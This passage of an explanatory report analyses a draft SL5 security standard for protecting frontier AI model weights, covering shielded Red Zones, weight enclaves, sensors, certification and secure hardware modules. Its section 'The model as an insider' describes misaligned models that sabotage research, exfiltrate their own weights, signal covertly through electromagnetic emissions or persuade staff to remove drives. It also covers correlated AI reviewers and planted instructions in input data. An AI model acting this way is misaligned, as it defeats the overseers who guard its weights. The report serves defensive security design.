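No later version appears to be public. A web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, updated on 4 June 2026, is still version 0.1 and has the same 43 controls. The draft is not a government standard, although Thiergart presented it at a workshop that NIST held in July (NIST, 2026). At the same workshop, Cosio presented AI705, an adaptation of the SCIF rules covering secure work areas and emanations. Four days later, NIST published a draft of its own and invited comments until September. That draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), examines threats and security gaps by comparing AI data centres with supercomputers.

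### Red Zones and Weight Enclaves

A Red Zone is an area built to rules based on those for SCIFs. Any system with network access to protected information must be inside one. Areas with no network path to that information are Black Zones, and both kinds can exist in the same building. Red Zones have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, and a separately conditioned power supply, which stops eavesdroppers from learning anything from the power line. They have no windows unless safety rules require them.

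Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only staff with the task force's highest clearance may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, must be escorted continuously by someone with that clearance, and everything they do must be logged.

The computers in the Red Zones form the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. It can still span several sites, including remote offices, through encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

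The Weight Enclaves are inside this network and contain the systems that work directly with the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only tested, cryptographically signed code. Researchers cannot program interactively there. Research experiments that AI models write and run take place elsewhere in the SL5 Network, in confined environments with few privileges. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped, but it uses the term more loosely than CISA does, since the enclaves exchange some data with the surrounding network.

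A physical limit on outbound data protects the connection between an enclave and the rest of the network. The limit is in the hardware, so it holds even if nobody notices an attempted theft. Unlike RAND, the task force gives no figure and tells each company to set one according to the size of its model. It also acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the results researchers need to send out of the enclave. To save capacity, an enclave can combine results before sending them, or remove the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

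This limit creates a serious problem for companies that train one model at several sites. The sites have to exchange updates, and a full update contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the model. A cap that holds back the weights will also hold back these updates. The task force gives the speculative example of couriers carrying updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives. That would replace a connection the company can limit with regular shipments of valuable data, whose safety would depend on the encryption and the couriers.

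Systems in the enclaves that process protected models also need shielded racks, in addition to the shielding of the room. The draft cites an NSA specification for a reduction of 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power. Because power in open space falls with the square of the distance, an eavesdropper who could read an unshielded signal from 1 kilometre away would have to bring the same equipment within

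1,000 m / √(10¹⁰) = 0.01 m

or 1 centimetre, of a rack shielded to that standard. Few rooms would leave an eavesdropper that close. The calculation covers only signals that travel through the air, and not those that follow a power cable out of the rack.

### The sensors that remain

Control SC-15(3) bans "wireless devices or collaborative computing devices (cameras, microphones, video conferencing)" from Red Zones. All equipment must use cables, and staff must remove or disable any wireless parts. This goes further than the commercial standards. Banning microphones also prevents most of the attacks in the voice experiments, which used ultrasound or lasers to put false speech into a microphone.

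The wording is ambiguous. NIST's explanation of the underlying control concerns eavesdropping on conversations, so an operator might claim that a silent surveillance camera is not a collaborative device. Read literally, the wording prohibits the camera, so the company would lose its recording of anyone who removes a drive and would have to rely mainly on the second person in the room as a witness. The control also does not mention speakers, which engineers must disable under RAND's SL5.

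Other sensors stay because the draft requires them. Every Red Zone must have an intrusion detection system with sensors at all entry points and motion detection inside, and the double-door entrances must have sensors that detect a second person slipping through. There will also be leak detectors and temperature sensors, because the computers need them.

Requiring equipment to use cables removes radio links but not interference that travels through wiring. In the PowerRadio experiments, such interference made a motion sensor report false movement. Shielding and conditioned power may reduce it in a Red Zone, although the task force specifies both to stop information from leaking out. No control in the draft requires testing how the remaining sensors respond to signals they were not designed to measure. A false alarm would not release any weights, but it could distract guards or lead them to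 distrust the system.

NIST's control on device authentication, IA-3, requires an organisation to list the devices that must prove their identity before they connect. In the draft, the task force lists only the AI accelerators (the specialised chips that run the model) in Weight Enclaves. These are a sensible priority because they handle the weights in readable form and manufacturers need years to add the necessary features. But the list omits the management controllers that can restart a server or repair its software. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating the network that connects such controllers as one of the most sensitive in the building and isolating it where possible.

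The draft omits CM-8, which requires a component inventory, and SC-42, which covers sensor capabilities. Its configuration section has only one control, on approved software. A company must keep an inventory of its suppliers and what each one provides, but that list does not show where a device is or what it can sense.

The omission of CM-8 matters little. FedRAMP already requires a component inventory, and IL6 includes FedRAMP's strictest requirements, so the complete SL5 standard should include one. SC-42 is less certain to be included. No FedRAMP class includes it, so it would have to come from another part of IL6, such as the baselines published by the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2014). Even then, NIST's explanation of SC-42 concentrates on phones and tablets. The task force could close the gap by requiring an inventory that records what every device in a Red Zone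 can sense and signal.

The draft leaves a practical difficulty with the cooling system unresolved. NVIDIA recommends connecting the building management system to the software that runs the servers, so that a leak can trigger a shutdown. If the SL5 Network may have no outside connections, the operator must either make the building management system part of the network, with all its controllers inside Red Zones, or cut the link and find another way to respond to leaks. Including the system would subject heating and cooling contractors to the escort rules, while cutting the link would remove a path into the network but might delay the response to a leak.

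### What the task force has not decided

An appendix lists questions on which the task force wants advice, several of them about the physical measures that seem most definite in the main text. For example, one section requires 100 decibels for racks, but in the appendix the task force asks whether a reduced specification would do. Each 20-decibel reduction would multiply an eavesdropper's range by ten, again assuming open space. Whether that matters depends on the shielding in the walls and how much guarded land surrounds the building.

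The task force has also not decided how to classify Red Zones for TEMPEST. TEMPEST zoning matches protective measures to the risk that someone outside can pick up a signal. It would help determine how much shielding a site needs, but the government's threat assessments are classified. A related question is whether a Weight Enclave needs its own building, its own room or only its own rack.

Another entry concerns how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. Two zones with no network link may still depend on the same pumps, and a controller that serves both could connect them. A fault or sabotage could also stop both zones at once. This matters more under the draft than in RAND's report, because the draft covers the integrity and availability of AI systems as well as the secrecy of weights.

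Self-certification may be the most consequential question. The government accredits its own SCIFs, but under the draft a company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the company's Red Zones. That person knows the site well and can act quickly, but also works for the company that would bear the cost of a refusal, possibly with thousands of chips sitting idle. The task force itself asks whether private certification provides meaningful assurance.

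*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, suggests that security audits in general should separate auditors from consultants, rotate assessors and give the government the right to make spot checks. With these safeguards, an outside assessor could review a Red Zone without the government having to accredit every room.

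Some of the engineering questions may be answered before anyone builds a full-scale site. MATS, a research training programme, says in its profile of Guy that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies. Engineers could use a mock hall to measure how much signal escapes from a rack at different levels of shielding and to test sensors with the building's actual wiring.

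### The model as an insider

The draft describes misaligned or compromised AI models, which may sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves, as a distinct form of insider threat. It leaves measures specific to them for a later version, on the grounds that defences against states overlap substantially with defences against models. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unsigned and unfinished website, likewise treats "AI as Insider Threat" as an optional addition to a basic version of SL5.

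In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute both disclosed cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions (summarised by the security company Red Sky Alliance, 2026). No publicly known incident involves a model removing its weights or sending data out through a peripheral device.

How far the defences overlap depends on whether they restrict data or people.

| Measure in the draft | Effect on a person | Effect on a model |
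|---|---|---|
| No outside network connection | Blocks online transfer, but a person can carry out a drive | Blocks online transfer |
| Physical cap on data leaving an enclave | Slows a transfer over the network, but not one on a drive | Slows a transfer over the network |
| No wireless devices | Removes a way to send data | Removes a way to send data |
| Shielded rooms and racks | Hinder eavesdropping from outside | Weaken any signal that a model creates by varying the computer's emissions |
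| Signed code only | Stops unapproved programs | Stops unapproved programs |
| Two-person presence, escorts and double doors | Make it harder to act alone or enter unnoticed | No direct effect |
| Vetting and rescreening | Help to identify unreliable staff | No direct effect |

The measures that restrict data work at least as well against a model as against a person, because a model cannot physically carry a drive away. They also do not depend on judging the model's intentions. The draft postpones measures specific to AI, but one reason it gives for shielded racks is that an advanced model might communicate covertly by varying a computer's electromagnetic emissions.

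The overlap does not extend to vetting, which can restrain a model only indirectly. Staff in the draft's highest tier go through interviews, checks with referees and rescreening every 13 months. If a model persuaded an employee to carry out a drive, the employee would still have to get past a colleague and a guarded door.

Signed code falls between the two groups. A signature shows that someone approved a program, but not that they understood it. The draft also requires two authorised people, at least one with the highest clearance, to approve important operations on the weights. As AI agents produce more code and more requests, companies will be tempted to let other agents do some of the review. Gekker and colleagues warn that this weakens the safeguard, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes and fall for the same tricks.

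Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a malicious request with probability q, and that ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both miss it is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

As an illustration, if each reviewer misses 10% of malicious requests (q = 10%) and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and with identical blind spots, both miss 10%, so the second reviewer adds nothing. Human reviewers may also stop reading requests when they must approve hundreds a day. Gekker and colleagues therefore favour limits that hold regardless of who reviews a request, such as network equipment mathematically proven to stop any process from uploading more than a set amount.

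An outsider might also turn a model against its owner by planting instructions in the data it reads. The draft requires companies to hold all external data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and to have people review anything suspicious. It acknowledges that even the best available screening is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

That rule covers data from outside, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a sensor inside the hall. This could matter if AI models start to run the building. At the July workshop, Soumyendu Sarkar of the computer company HPE gave a talk on AI agents that manage a data centre's computing, liquid cooling and energy use. If such agents ran a hall, a false temperature reading would go directly to a model that controls equipment outside the servers. A company could avoid giving its most sensitive models this extra access by using a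 smaller model or conventional software for the task.

Physical containment also has a limit that revising the draft is unlikely to remove. Thiergart argued in 2025 that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

### Hardware built to keep the weights in

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by running the model in an isolated part of the hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. The draft requires AI accelerators to control this isolation themselves, so that weights stay protected even if an attacker takes over the rest of the server.

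Chips on the market do not fully meet this requirement. The task force notes that memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation depends on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks. An attacker could also combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. One remedy is for the chip to check the order of operations as well as each operation. Another is to merge many operations into larger blocks and verify that these do not leak.

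Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. It would have no operating system or general-purpose software. Other computers could send it questions and receive answers through a very limited interface, which would have no command for reading out the weights. A device this simple might also be easier to verify mathematically than an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

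Such a module would make the other devices in a rack less important, because someone who took over a management controller or a network card would find no readable weights there. The module would still need protection against emanations, and its answers could still leak information, because an attacker can learn about a model by asking it many questions.

For this reason, one of the agenda's proposed projects is an interface that limits how much each answer reveals. The module might return only the most likely next words instead of the probability of every word, withhold the model's reasoning, or add a little random noise. It could also look for patterns of questions that suggest an attempt to copy the model. Banks and governments already use sealed devices that work with encryption keys without releasing them, but those devices perform only a few operations, which researchers have studied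 for decades. Gekker and colleagues know of no equivalent research for AI models.

The experts ranked the module eighth in importance among the agenda's priorities, but it did not make their list of the ten most cost-effective. Their support is also not independent of the earlier proposals. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, is a senior author of the agenda, and three other authors, Gil Gekker, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina, are named in the draft standard's acknowledgements.

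The module only partly suits the draft's main use case. It would mainly answer questions with a finished model, while a company automating its research also has to train, adjust and study models. Training changes the weights constantly, and studying a model requires seeing inside it. These tasks will have to stay in Weight Enclaves on less specialised chips unless a later design supports them securely.
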